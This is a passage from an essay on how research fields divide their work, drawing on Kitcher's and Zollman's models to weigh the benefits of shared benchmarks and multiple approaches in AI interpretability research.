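Kitcher's argument, on the other hand, gets stronger as a field grows. In the earlier example, a hundred researchers all working on the first approach have a 0.588 chance of success, slightly lower than the 0.597 for ten researchers split six-four. If the hundred split sixty-forty, their chance rises to 0.74. The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Once an approach has nearly reached its limit, extra people are more useful on another one. A field with only a handful of researchers might reasonably put them all on the best idea, especially if each approach needs several people before it produces anything, but this is much harder to justify in a field with several hundred.

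Zollman's effect probably weakens as a field grows. More people collect more data, so a run of bad luck is less likely to mislead everyone. But growth protects a field only if its evidence is varied. A hundred papers about one model and its public dictionary may all contain the same mistake, and more papers of the same kind won't reveal it.

### Agreement on tests alone

Researchers could try to get the benefits of agreement without the drawbacks by agreeing on tests and leaving everyone free to choose their own theory. Kitcher's model assumes something like this, since his chemists can tell whether an answer is right, whichever method produced it. If they couldn't, dividing the labour would achieve nothing, so a field with several approaches needs a common test more than a field with one.

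Researchers in large fields may also accept new methods more readily when they can check them for themselves. A blog post about Chu and Evans's study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (PNAS, 2021), suggests that such tools, including CRISPR and deep learning, are exceptions to the slowdown the study describes. This is only an opinion, but the rapid spread of neural networks through speech recognition fits it.

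But speech researchers had also given up on neural networks years earlier, even though they measured error rates the same way. The scientists in Zollman's model can also abandon the better option, despite agreeing completely about what counts as a success. A common test makes it easier to recognise a good method when someone brings it back, but it does little to ensure that anyone is still working on it.

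A public score may lead people to abandon a method that starts slowly. In early 2025 parameter decomposition worked only on toy networks, so it would have come last in any contest on real language models. A funder who followed the scores would have stopped paying for it before its developers got it to work on a real language model.

The choice of test also matters. The phage group's agreement left out viruses that lie dormant in their hosts, and a benchmark for steering models will similarly miss a method that explains a great deal but steers badly. Using several tests reduces this problem. To help readers judge methods that take longer to develop, researchers could publish how many people have worked on each method, and for how long, next to its score. Readers would then know when one method had received far more work than another.
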